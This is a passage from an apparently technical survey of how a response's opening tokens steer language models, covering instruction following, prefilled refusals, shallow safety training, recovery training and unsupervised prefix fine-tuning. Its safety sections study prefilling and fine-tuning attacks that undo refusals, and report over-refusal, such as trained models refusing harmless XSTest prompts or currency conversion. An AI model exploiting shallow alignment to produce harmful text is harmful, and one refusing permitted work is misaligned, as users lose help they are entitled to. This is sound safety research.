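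Gan, Li and Luo (2026) found more such failures in *To Intervene or Not*, which tested the method with nine models on six benchmarks. Some pairs of base and guiding models improved greatly, while others scored below the unaided base model. Scores tended to be worse when the guiding model supplied more than about 20% of the tokens. Capping its share at 15% lowered scores on the difficult pairs even further, so frequent intervention seems to be a symptom of poor suggestions, because a bad word makes the base model unsure again and triggers another suggestion. Gan and colleagues instead average the two models' distributions at uncertain positions and give the guiding model more weight when it is confident, which improved results on difficult pairs by up to 50%.

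*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) raises a related problem with specialised base models. Such a model may be uncertain about technical terms as well as phrasing, and both Nudging and blending let a general-purpose guide influence which term is used.

In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) also inserted tokens at uncertain positions, but they replaced the small chat model with a reward model, which scores complete responses. Their method uses the reward model's gradients to calculate which token is most likely to raise the score, inserts that token, and has the language model write the next segment. It tries several such tokens and keeps the segment with the highest reward. This improved safety, helpfulness and reasoning. However, Lin and Zhang started from instruction-tuned models, so their results can't show how much instruction tuning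 the inserted tokens could replace.

### Training without instructions, and fifteen adjusted tokens

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, asked how much information a base model needs before it starts following instructions. They removed parts of ordinary SFT and compared the resulting models with one tuned in the usual way on LIMA's roughly 1,000 examples. An automatic judge compared pairs of answers on AlpacaEval, correcting for length. A win rate of 50% means the two models are equally good.

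| Change to the base model | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| SFT on responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| SFT on maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| SFT on poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| SFT on short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| SFT on recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| SFT on chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% | – |

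**Response tuning** trains a model on the LIMA responses with every instruction replaced by an empty string, so the model learns what good responses look like without seeing what they answer. In the earlier notation, it minimises $-\log p_\theta(r)$ instead of $-\log p_\theta(r \mid x)$. If we treat 50% as the fully tuned model's score, response tuning recovered 86% of the gain for Llama-2-7B, although win rates are only a rough basis for that calculation.

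The base model could apparently match responses to instructions before tuning. Hewitt and colleagues took random pairs of instructions and checked whether a model gave a higher probability to an instruction's own response than to the other instruction's response. The Llama-2 base model did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 77.4%. Before tuning, though, other kinds of text were more probable than either response.

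Neither the speaker labels nor restated instructions in the training data explain response tuning's results. Response tuning still won 41.8% of comparisons with the neutral labels A and B in place of "user" and "assistant", which could themselves suggest a conversation. About a tenth of the LIMA responses begin by restating the instruction, which could teach the model to connect instructions with responses, but rewriting those responses left OLMo's win rate almost unchanged, at 43.3%.

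*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) found similar results with newer models and human raters. Averaged over three training sets, response-tuned Gemma-2 models gave acceptable answers to 84% of instructions at 2 billion parameters and 90% at 9 billion. They won 37.6% and 40.0% of comparisons, respectively, against models trained with ordinary instruction tuning.

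Leaving instructions out of training mattered more when a request had several parts. On a benchmark that counts how many separate requirements an answer meets, Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of them after instruction tuning and 69% after response tuning. One prompt required keywords in brackets *after* each exam question, but the response-tuned model put them before it.

**Single-task tuning** goes further by training on responses that would be wrong for most requests. A model that Hewitt and colleagues trained only on maths word problems still explained how US states got their names, though it often ended its answers with four hash signs and a number, as the training solutions do. Chess was the only training task that failed, and the model trained on it answered nearly everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because nearly all chess games begin with the same few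 moves. If so, the rigid opening would have determined the rest of the response, but they did not test this.

**The rule-based adapter** involves no training. At each position it gives every token $w$ a score $s(w)$, and the combined model uses

$$p(w \mid x, r_{<t}) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x, r_{<t})\; e^{s(w)}.$$

A score of 1 multiplies a token's probability by about 2.7 before renormalisation, and a score of −5 divides it by about 150. There are three rules, and a token's scores add up:

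1. The token that ends the response gets $15n/250$, where $n$ is the number of response tokens so far.
2. Fifteen tokens get a fixed score at every position. The left angle bracket, with or without a space before it, and the vertical bar get −4. "I", with or without a space before it, gets −5. "We" and "What" get −3, and "should" gets −6. The asterisk, the hyphen, one hash sign, two hash signs, a run of spaces, the line break and the exclamation mark get +1.
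3. Every token that has already appeared in the response gets −1.5.

The published code differs from this description in two ways. It gives "What" a value of −5, and it also applies the repetition penalty to tokens from the instruction. Hewitt and colleagues chose the penalties after seeing how the base model failed. For example, it repeated the brackets and bars of the conversation format and used words such as "I" and "should" to refuse harmless requests.

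The adapter won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as the best single-task tuning of the same model. The win rate fell to 16.3% without the fixed token scores, to 14.3% without the repetition penalty, and to 10.4% without the rule that makes stopping more likely as the response grows. This last rule mattered most, but it has almost no effect on the opening, because it multiplies the probability of stopping by only 1.35 after five tokens, compared with about 400 after 100 tokens. Failing to stop may therefore hurt a base model's score as much as a poor start.

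Response tuning and single-task tuning train on every token of the response, and the rules apply at every position, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of the opening tokens. They support the broader claim that a base model needs only a small or crude intervention to follow instructions. Nudging, a different method, also supports that claim. Only PreTTY supports the narrower claim that the intervention can be confined to the opening tokens, and it does so mainly for translation.

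### Limiting the help to the opening

Song and colleagues tested that narrower claim on open-ended requests. A 3-billion-parameter chat model that they had trained with DPO drafts the start of the response, and a large base model writes the rest. The base model takes over once it assigns high probability to consecutive tokens of the draft (by default, a geometric mean of at least 0.8 over six tokens).

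With Llama-3-70B as the base model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 2.5% to 20.1%, compared with 7.8% for URIAL. The harmlessness score on another benchmark rose from 47.0% to 98.2%. Song and colleagues did not include the tuned version of Llama-3-70B in this comparison, so we can't calculate a recovery rate.

The small model's drafts could be up to 512 tokens long, and on open-ended requests the base model often took over late. In a sample of 100 responses, it took over in the middle of the detailed answer in 57 and while the draft was still discussing the question in 33. Settings that made the small model write more also raised the AlpacaEval score, so the small model may account for a good part of that score. But the gains were larger with larger base models, so the base model's continuation mattered as well.

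On GSM8K, where the switch came early, the results were quite different. Llama-3-70B scored 82.2% with or without a drafted opening. Gemma-2-2B scored 33.6% alone and 39.1% when the small chat model started its answers, while that chat model scored 77.3% by itself. Gemma's gain was small compared with the gap between the two models, as we would expect if a short opening mainly selects among things the base model can already do. The prompts also included worked examples, so the base model had less to gain from being shown the format.

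In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared steering only the first tokens of a response with steering at random positions and at positions where the language model was uncertain. To steer, they trained a model to predict how good a response would turn out to be from its first part, and used those predictions to reweight the language model's most likely next tokens.

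Steering only a small share of tokens, starting at the beginning of the response, worked well for refusing harmful requests. Steering further into the response soon stopped helping, and this strategy did worse on ordinary requests. Steering at uncertain positions gave the best results on both kinds of request for nearly every share of tokens tested. The test used two small models, 100 prompts of each kind and a reward model as the judge, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere. The difference between the two kinds of request makes sense because a refusal depends largely on how the response begins, while a helpful answer involves further choices along the way.

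## Refusal openings and the depth of safety training

Changing only the opening should work especially well for refusals, and a fixed opening does recover most of the effect of safety training on harmful requests. It does much worse when the test also includes harmless requests.

### Stock phrases on harmful requests

Qi and colleagues tested base and chat models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and had GPT-4 judge whether each response was harmful. The chat models began nearly all their responses with a few stock phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the chat version of Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

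The researchers then prefilled the base models' responses with phrases like these. The table shows the share of harmful responses and the recovery rates, calculated relative to the chat models without prefilling.

| Prefilled opening | Llama-2-7B: harmful | Recovery rate | Gemma-7B: harmful | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | – | 85.4% | – |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 76% | 8.7% | 92% |
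| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 92% | 2.7% | 99% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 79% | 14.1% | 86% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 97% | 1.0% | 101% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 88% | 3.9% | 98% |
| Chat model, no prefilling | 0% | 100% | 2.1% | 100% |

Qi and colleagues attribute this to the base models' pretraining, since text that starts with a refusal rarely goes on to comply. The differences between the phrases fit that explanation. An apology can still lead into an answer, as in "I apologize for the delay", but adding "but I cannot" rules out most such continuations. However, the test counts every response that isn't harmful as a success, so a rambling or irrelevant continuation scores the same as a clear refusal.

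The chat models' own training seems to have worked in much the same way. The KL divergence between chat and base model, measured over identical harmful answers, was far higher at the first few positions than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, where the divergence started at about 1.8 and fell to about 0.5. The later changes still add up to more than the early ones over a long response.

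Safety tests can miss whether training changed only the start of a response or the later tokens too. In an extreme case, training reduces the probability of a harmful response's first token to zero and leaves everything after that token unchanged. The model then never produces the response in an ordinary test, but if given that token, it continues as harmfully as before. This shallow safety training is easier to undo than training that also changes the continuation.

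### Refusing the right requests

HEx-PHI contains only harmful instructions, so a program that answered every message with "I cannot fulfill your request" would get a perfect score. Prefilling a refusal does nearly the same thing. A useful model must be likely to refuse harmful requests and unlikely to refuse harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues used the base model Olmo-3-7B to sample eight responses to each prompt in XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. WildGuard, a model trained to classify such responses, labelled each one as a refusal or not and, separately, as harmful or not.

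| Prefilled opening | Refusals, unsafe prompts | Refusals, safe prompts | Difference (points) | Harmful responses, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 50.8 | 27.3% |
| "I'm sorry" | 99.4% | 89.1% | 10.3 | 0.1% |
| Period, blank line, "Okay" | 81.9% | 4.2% | 77.7 | 0.2% |
| "Okay," without the blank line | 38.3% | 9.2% | 29.1 | 42.4% |

Prefilling the apology stopped nearly all harmful responses, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts from the equivalent of 14 out of 250 to 223 out of 250. The model was much worse at telling harmful requests from safe ones than it was without prefilling.

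Prefilling a blank line followed by "Okay", which nearly doubled the same model's accuracy on maths problems, made its refusals more selective. The model discussed the request before responding. For example, it called one unsafe prompt "a serious and illegal question" and then refused. About 18% of its responses to unsafe prompts were not refusals, but WildGuard judged only 1% of these non-refusals harmful, compared with 62% when nothing was prefilled.

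This selectivity doesn't carry over to other models. In two Qwen3 base models, the apology had similar effects, but the deliberative opening lowered refusals of unsafe prompts. Even in Olmo, removing the period and blank line reversed the effect. Wang and colleagues connect such differences to the training documents in which each opening appeared, so the plain meaning of an opening's words doesn't reliably predict its effect.

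Olmo's base model could also distinguish somewhat between unsafe and safe prompts without prefilling, refusing 56.3% of the unsafe ones and only 5.5% of the safe ones. When Wang and colleagues searched for the model's most probable openings, "I'm sorry" ranked sixth on a separate set of unsafe prompts and was not in the top 20 on ordinary prompts. The model may have learned this distinction from its pretraining data, which included documents with assistant-style refusals.

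Safety training also has to teach a model when to refuse. The high recovery rates on HEx-PHI don't measure this, because every prompt in the test should be refused.

### Training an opening for safety

Training can make the opening depend on the request, whereas a fixed prefill is always the same. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues tried this in *SAFEPATH* (2025) with two reasoning models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The models' developers had trained them on reasoning written by the larger DeepSeek-R1.

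SAFEPATH trains a model to begin its reasoning about harmful prompts with "Let's think about safety first". The loss on those prompts covers only the eight tokens of this opening, which makes it opening-only tuning with $k = 8$. To preserve the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning, the researchers also trained it on maths problems with full solutions. Training took 1.5 minutes, compared with 435 minutes for a method that trains on direct refusals.

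On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, the share of harmful responses fell from 37.3% to zero in the larger model and from 49.2% to 10.4% in the smaller one. Two methods that trained the larger model on full responses left its share at 20.8% and 17.3%. The larger model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.4% to 84.0%, while the smaller model's hardly changed.

The wording of the trained opening affected safety and accuracy. When Jeung and colleagues trained the larger model to start with "I can't answer this question for safety reasons", harmful responses on another benchmark, BeaverTails, fell to 2.0%, compared with 7.7% for SAFEPATH. But accuracy on MATH-500 dropped to 75.8%. When they trained it to start with "I think it's a harmful request" instead, accuracy dropped to 47.6%. The model had started to use these openings on maths problems too, and in one case it refused to convert currencies.

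SAFEPATH's gentler opening had a similar problem on harmless requests that look dangerous. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) retested it and several other methods on XSTest. Most errors in the table are over-refusals, though the judge also counted compliance with harmful requests as errors. The full-response method is STAR-1, which fine-tunes all weights on 1,000 safety examples.

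| Method, 8-billion-parameter model | Harmful responses, StrongReject | Errors, XSTest | Accuracy, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 5.2% | 75.2% |
| "Let's think about safety first", prefilled | 10.5% | 22.4% | 67.4% |
| The same sentence, trained (SAFEPATH) | 2.6% | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| One trained vector (SafeToken) | 2.2% | 11.6% | 75.2% |
| Training on full responses (STAR-1) | 0.3% | 25.2% | 76.6% |

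On StrongReject, prefilling recovered 72% of STAR-1's effect and SAFEPATH recovered 94%. On XSTest, SAFEPATH made about three times as many errors as STAR-1. This may be because the only harmless examples in SAFEPATH's training data were maths problems, which look nothing like XSTest's safe prompts.

The XSTest figures also show that training on the opening changed the continuation. If SAFEPATH had only changed how often the model writes the sentence, the error rate on each prompt would lie between the rates with and without the sentence, so the average could be at most $22.4 + 5.2 = 27.6\%$. The measured average was 74.8%, so the model must have become more likely to refuse after the sentence, or after other openings, even though the loss on harmful prompts covered only the sentence.

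Yang, Yu and colleagues propose SafeToken, which freezes all of the model's weights and trains a single vector of 4,096 numbers that sits at the start of the response like an extra token. They trained the vector on 1,000 safety examples with the standard loss over the text that follows it, so SafeToken resembles prefix-tuning more than opening-only tuning.

The vector's position was crucial. With a vector trained for the front of the user's prompt instead, the model still gave harmful responses to 41.9% of StrongReject's requests. Even in its intended position, SafeToken protected less well than STAR-1 against prompts that disguise a harmful request, and it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's XSTest errors from 13.2% to 37.2%.

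Yang, Yu and colleagues chose that position after examining the models' hidden states, the vectors a model computes at each token. They identified directions in these states associated with refusals in ordinary chat models, and measured how strongly the reasoning models' states pointed in those directions. While the reasoning models read a harmful prompt, this refusal signal stayed fairly close to that of chat models from the same family, but it dropped sharply at the first token of the response. Nearly all responses began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", including those that ended in a refusal. The size of the drop varied widely between models, and one model showed a similar drop on harmless prompts, so the drop alone isn't a reliable sign of danger.

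In *SHALLOWDEFEND* (2026), Ma, Liu and colleagues had their model state explicitly whether it would refuse. At each turn of a conversation, the model assesses what the user wants, writes COMPLY or REFUSE, and then replies. Before any training, forcing the model to write REFUSE produced a safe reply in every case, so training only had to teach the model to make the right decision.

The training uses RL on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations. The reward is 1 if the model's decision in the last turn matches the known type of conversation and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise. A variant updates the model only on the tokens before the reply, which works because the reply is conditioned on the decision.

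Across five tests with harmful multi-turn conversations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave safe replies 59.9% of the time. The new format alone raised this to 66.3%, and training raised it to 90.4%. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts also rose, from 10.0% in the original model to 20.4%. In Qwen3-8B, safe replies rose from 46.1% to 93.4% and refusals of harmless prompts from 7.2% to 26.4%. The models over-refused borderline prompts even though training rewarded correct decisions and harmless conversations made up half the training data.

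### Why training concentrates on the first tokens

Full-response safety training includes every token of a refusal in its loss, but its effect is concentrated in the first few. The data may be part of the reason. As Qi and colleagues point out, people who write example responses don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. RL has a similar gap. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never samples a response that starts harmfully, so training rarely penalizes it for continuing one.

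Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a mathematical argument based on how predictable a refusal becomes once it has started. Training changes the weights according to the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in each weight. The argument uses the model's logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities, and has four steps:

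1. **Assumption.** For every response in the safety data and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model gives each actual next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$. Lyu and colleagues call this autoregressive consistency.
2. **Probabilities become insensitive to logits.** When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes in the logits barely affect the distribution. The matrix of derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the logits has a norm below $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$.
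3. **Late tokens contribute little to an update.** If the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights are bounded by a constant $C$, the derivatives of the late probabilities with respect to the weights stay below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. The SFT and DPO losses are both built from such per-token probabilities, so the early tokens dominate their gradients.
4. **The pattern persists.** Because the first update barely changes the late distributions, the assumption still holds afterwards with a slightly larger $\epsilon$. Repeating the argument covers any fixed number of updates.

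If the model assigns probability $p$ to the correct token, the gradient of the SFT loss with respect to the logits has a length between $1 - p$ and $\sqrt{2}\,(1 - p)$. The length is at least 0.99 for a token with a probability of 1%, such as the start of a refusal in a base model that rarely refuses, and at most about 0.014 for a token with a probability of 99%, such as a predictable word later in the refusal.

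The last step also assumes that the second derivatives and the loss gradient stay bounded, and the largest learning rate it permits is inversely proportional to the number of updates. The theorem therefore covers only training that moves the weights a limited distance.

The main assumption holds only loosely in real models. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to tokens in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probabilities rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off at around 0.5. They argue that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings mean the same thing. But a token at 0.5 still has a gradient of at least 0.5 with respect to the logits, and a refusal has many more late tokens than early ones. Some of those later updates probably just favour one wording over an equivalent one, which wouldn't affect safety. The theory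 explains why the early tokens change more than the later ones, but it doesn't establish that the later ones hardly change.

Bach and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They argue that the gradient weakens at later positions for two reasons. First, a later token depends on a longer context, which dilutes its training signal as the signal passes through the attention layers. Second, a token influences only the predictions that come after it, so the computation at a later position receives gradients from fewer terms of the loss.

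This account is less formal and incomplete. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so stronger gradients at early positions do not by themselves explain why the model's behavior at later positions would stay the same. The account also predicts weaker gradients for late tokens however surprising they are, whereas Lyu and colleagues predict weak gradients only where the model already expects the token. Qi and colleagues measured the loss and gradient when new training data clashed with a chat model's usual openings, and found that both were much larger at the first positions. This result fits the argument from predictability but doesn't rule out the less formal account.

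Bach and colleagues also looked for signs of unfinished training in what they call base-favoured tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. At the first positions they counted about 45 such tokens in harmful contexts and 30 in harmless ones. From the fifteenth position on, the counts were about 35 and 25. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. The counts are hard to interpret, because any two different distributions must each favour some tokens. Intervening on these tokens gives stronger evidence that they matter. When responses had started badly, lowering the tokens' logits during generation, in proportion to the gap between the two models, cut the rate of harmful completions from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on most general benchmarks changed by a point or two.

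### Teaching a model to recover

If ordinary safety data never show a refusal after a bad start, the obvious remedy is to add examples that do. Qi and colleagues built 256 of them from a harmful instruction $x$, a harmful response $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model sees the first $k$ tokens of $h$ and learns to produce the refusal from there, with the loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k}).$$

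Qi and colleagues trained the model to refuse after the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer. Half the time $k$ is 0, which is ordinary safety training, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. A refusal is an unlikely continuation of a harmful answer, so it produces a large gradient well into the response, which works against the predictability that Lyu and colleagues describe. To preserve the model's other behavior, Qi and colleagues also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with the original model's answers.

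When a response already contained five harmful tokens, the original Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases and the retrained version in 2.8%. After 40 harmful tokens, the figures were 57.0% and 4.5%. Retraining also increased the KL divergence from the base model at later token positions. The win rate on AlpacaEval fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

These examples teach the model to recover only when a response is harmful from its first token. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained on harmful passages placed at different points within a refusal. For each example, they tried 32 random points, picked the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful passage rather than resume the refusal, and trained the model to refuse from there. They compared this with plain refusal training and with Qi and colleagues' method, again on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table shows how often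 the model kept producing harmful text after a harmful passage of 50 or 100 tokens.

| Additional training | At the start, 50 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | Within a refusal, 50 tokens | Within a refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 80.4% | 84.3% | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| Recovery at the start | 9.0% | 20.9% | 22.3% | 34.3% |
| Recovery within a refusal | 11.0% | 21.2% | 3.4% | 5.9% |

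As the theory predicts, more training on plain refusals did not help the model recover. Training it to recover from passages at the start of a response carried over partly to passages within a refusal. Training on passages within a refusal worked nearly as well for passages at the start as training on those directly. Both kinds of recovery training used 50-token passages, and both worked less well when the passage at the start was 100 tokens long, so recovery still depended partly on the passage length used in training.

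Bach and colleagues turned their intervention on base-favoured tokens into a training method. The model learns to match a teacher whose logits are 1.2 times the chat model's minus 0.2 times the base model's, which exaggerates the changes from tuning. A further penalty lowers the logits of base-favoured tokens in harmful contexts. The method reduced the success rate of attacks by 48–98% across Llama and Qwen models.

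*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains a reasoning model to keep considering safety for longer by rewarding safe reasoning. The trained model's KL divergence from the model before this training stayed high throughout responses to safety-related prompts and low on general ones. Training that is both deep and selective should produce this pattern, but KL divergence shows only that the distribution changed, and safety tests are needed to establish whether it improved.

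*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models can recover some ability to refuse partway through an answer without retraining. While the model is writing, software inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn. The model's hidden states at those tokens separate harmful from harmless responses, more clearly as the response gets longer. States at the last ordinary token do not separate them well. Chat models apparently retain the information needed to refuse mid-answer, and the inserted tokens make it usable by recreating the position where refusals usually start.

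### Protecting the opening in later fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a chat model again for a particular task, and this can weaken its refusals even when the new data are harmless. If safety depends heavily on the first few tokens, limiting how far those tokens change should protect it. Qi and colleagues replaced the usual SFT loss at position $t$ with

$$-\frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{p_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})}{p_{\text{chat}}(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})}\right),$$

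where $p_{\text{chat}}$ is the chat model before the new training. At first this has the same gradient as ordinary SFT. As a token becomes more probable than it was in the original model, the gradient shrinks, and it shrinks faster when $\beta_t$ is large. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token's probability has risen tenfold, its gradient has 2% of its ordinary weight when $\beta_t = 2$ and 89% when $\beta_t = 0.1$.

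The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave harmful responses to 1.5% of the test prompts before fine-tuning. Task scores are ROUGE-1 for the first two tasks and accuracy for the third.

| Fine-tuning task | Harmful, ordinary SFT | Harmful, constrained | Task score, ordinary SFT | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising dialogues | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
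| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The constraint preserved most of the model's safety, with little loss of performance on the first two tasks. On GSM8K, where the model scored 25.5% before fine-tuning, the constraint reduced the gain from fine-tuning by about a quarter. Gemma's chat model had no such loss on GSM8K, but ordinary fine-tuning had barely affected its safety either. In three deliberate attempts to remove Llama's safety training, the constraint kept the rate of harmful responses to 5–11%, compared with 80–91% without it.

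Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, protect particular words instead of particular positions. They compared the chat and base versions of Qwen2.5-7B on safe responses to harmful questions and picked the 50 tokens whose average probability had risen most. The top ten included "I", "'m", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

Adding 5 to the logits of these tokens at every step cut the base model's harmful responses from 33.5% to 0.5%, while the same boost to 50 random tokens had no such effect. The experiment used only harmful prompts, so, like prefilled refusals, it doesn't show whether the model would still answer harmless ones. It may not, since the rule-based adapter of Hewitt and colleagues subtracted 5 from the score of "I" to stop a base model from refusing harmless requests.

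Their fine-tuning method, PACT, uses a target that varies with the request instead of a constant boost. At each position, it penalises the model for departing from the original chat model's relative probabilities among the 50 tokens, and it leaves the rest of the vocabulary largely free to change. In tests on four model families, with up to 10% harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, 5.75% to 9.27% of responses on StrongReject were harmful, and task accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. On another benchmark, HarmBench, 13.5% to 29.5% of responses were still harmful.

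## Training on only the first 8 to 128 tokens of reasoning answers

Ji and colleagues applied opening-only tuning to maths and science questions, without a teacher, known answers or a reward. Their method, unsupervised prefix fine-tuning (UPFT), trains a model mainly on openings it wrote itself. In their tests, UPFT did about as well as a standard method that samples 16 full solutions per question and keeps a correct one. It is not obvious why a model would improve by imitating its own unfiltered text.

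### The method

UPFT needs a set of questions but no answers:

1. The model writes one complete answer to each of a small random share of the questions, usually 10%. Nobody checks whether these answers are correct.
2. For every other question, the model writes only the first $k$ tokens of one answer.
3. The model trains on both kinds of text with the ordinary SFT loss. When it trains on an opening, the question comes with an added request for "the initial step towards resolving the question" and a remark that this step might not be the whole solution.

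Ji and colleagues used $k = 8$ for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and $k = 32$ for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. They used $k = 128$ for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B because its responses are more than four times as long as those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

### Openings that different solutions share

A model's different solutions to a question tend to start the same way. Ji and colleagues call this prefix self-consistency, and their method relies on it. They sampled 1,000 solutions to each of 500 questions and found a lot of overlap, more in Qwen than in Llama. In one example, Qwen's 16 answers to a problem about packing textbooks into boxes all began with the same 16 words, most of which restated the question.

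They also tested how much the start of a solution affects its outcome. For each question, they took one correct and one incorrect solution, cut both after $t$ tokens, and had the model finish each 32 times. Llama succeeded 54.2% of the time from scratch and 96.2% of the time after 512 tokens of a correct solution. Success was much rarer after a long stretch of an incorrect solution. Over the first 16 tokens, however, success rates hardly differed between the two kinds of solution. After four tokens, Qwen succeeded 85.7% of the time from the correct solutions and 86.1% from the incorrect ones.

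Ji and colleagues infer that openings don't need checking, since an opening from a wrong solution is as good as one from a right solution. But the same finding limits what a model can gain by favouring some of its openings over others. Let $s(c)$ be the model's accuracy on a question after opening $c$, and $m$ the average of $s$ over the openings it samples. Correct solutions contain opening $c$ with probability $p(c \mid x)\,s(c)/m$, and a little algebra gives

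$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{incorrect}] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{m(1-m)}.$$

If the difference is zero, the variance is too, so every opening the model tends to write leads to the right answer equally often, and changing the openings' probabilities can't change accuracy. The measurement isn't precise enough to establish that the difference is zero. With $m = 0.86$, a difference of one percentage point would correspond to a standard deviation of about 3.5 points between openings, which leaves room for small gains. The measurement also covers only openings the model already writes. An opening it rarely produces, like the "Okay" that Wang and colleagues supplied to Olmo, could have a much larger effect.

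Ji and colleagues give a mathematical motivation too. If $a$ is the correct answer to the question, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\log p(a \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c \mid x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x, c)} \log p(a \mid x, c, y).$$

They call the outer average coverage and the inner one accuracy. A short opening covers many possible solutions, while a long one better indicates whether the answer will be right, so they expect some intermediate length to balance the two. The bound doesn't support this, because the two averages together are an average over complete responses, which makes the right-hand side the same for every $k$. The inequality also doesn't show that training on sampled openings would raise either average.

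Ji and colleagues therefore chose $k$ by experiment. Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 was highest with 8 tokens, at 52.0%, while Qwen's was stable from 8 to 32 tokens. They ran these comparisons, and those for the share of complete answers, on the same MATH-500 problems as in their main results. This slightly favours UPFT, because the settings were chosen partly for how well they happened to do on those problems.

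### Results and costs

The training questions came from four sources: PRM (12,000 questions), OMI2 (600,000), LIMO (819) and U-Hard, a set of 100,000 difficult questions that Ji and colleagues collected online. They tested the models with greedy decoding on GSM8K, MATH-500, the AIME 2024 competition and GPQA Diamond, which has multiple-choice graduate-level science questions. The table shows averages over the four benchmarks, as Ji and colleagues list them with their code. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps a correct solution out of 16 and trains on the whole solution.

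| Model | Training questions | Before training | SFT on complete own answers | UPFT | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRM | 36.2 | 36.0 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | PRM | 51.4 | 50.4 | 52.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | OMI2 | 51.4 | 49.7 | 52.9 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LIMO | 51.4 | 51.9 | 52.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | U-Hard | 51.4 | 51.3 | 54.5 | – |
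| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | PRM | 57.2 | – | 58.7 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | LIMO | 57.2 | 57.2 | 60.6 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | U-Hard | 57.2 | 56.4 | 61.6 | – |

UPFT recovered 91% of the gain from rejection sampling for Llama and 100% for Qwen. A recovery rate can't be calculated for the DeepSeek model because rejection sampling didn't improve it.

UPFT also used far fewer tokens than rejection sampling. For Llama, rejection sampling generated 36.9 million tokens and trained on 2.3 million, whereas UPFT generated and trained on 0.2 million. For Qwen, the figures were 51.7 million and 3.2 million, compared with 0.6 million for UPFT. For the DeepSeek model, they were 318 million and 19.9 million, compared with 5 million for UPFT. Most of the reduction in generated tokens comes from writing one short sample per question instead of 16 long ones.

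When Ji and colleagues took openings only from correct solutions, the averages rose by only a further 0.1 to 0.5 points. This agrees with their finding that the first few tokens of correct and incorrect solutions are about equally good.

### How firm the gains are

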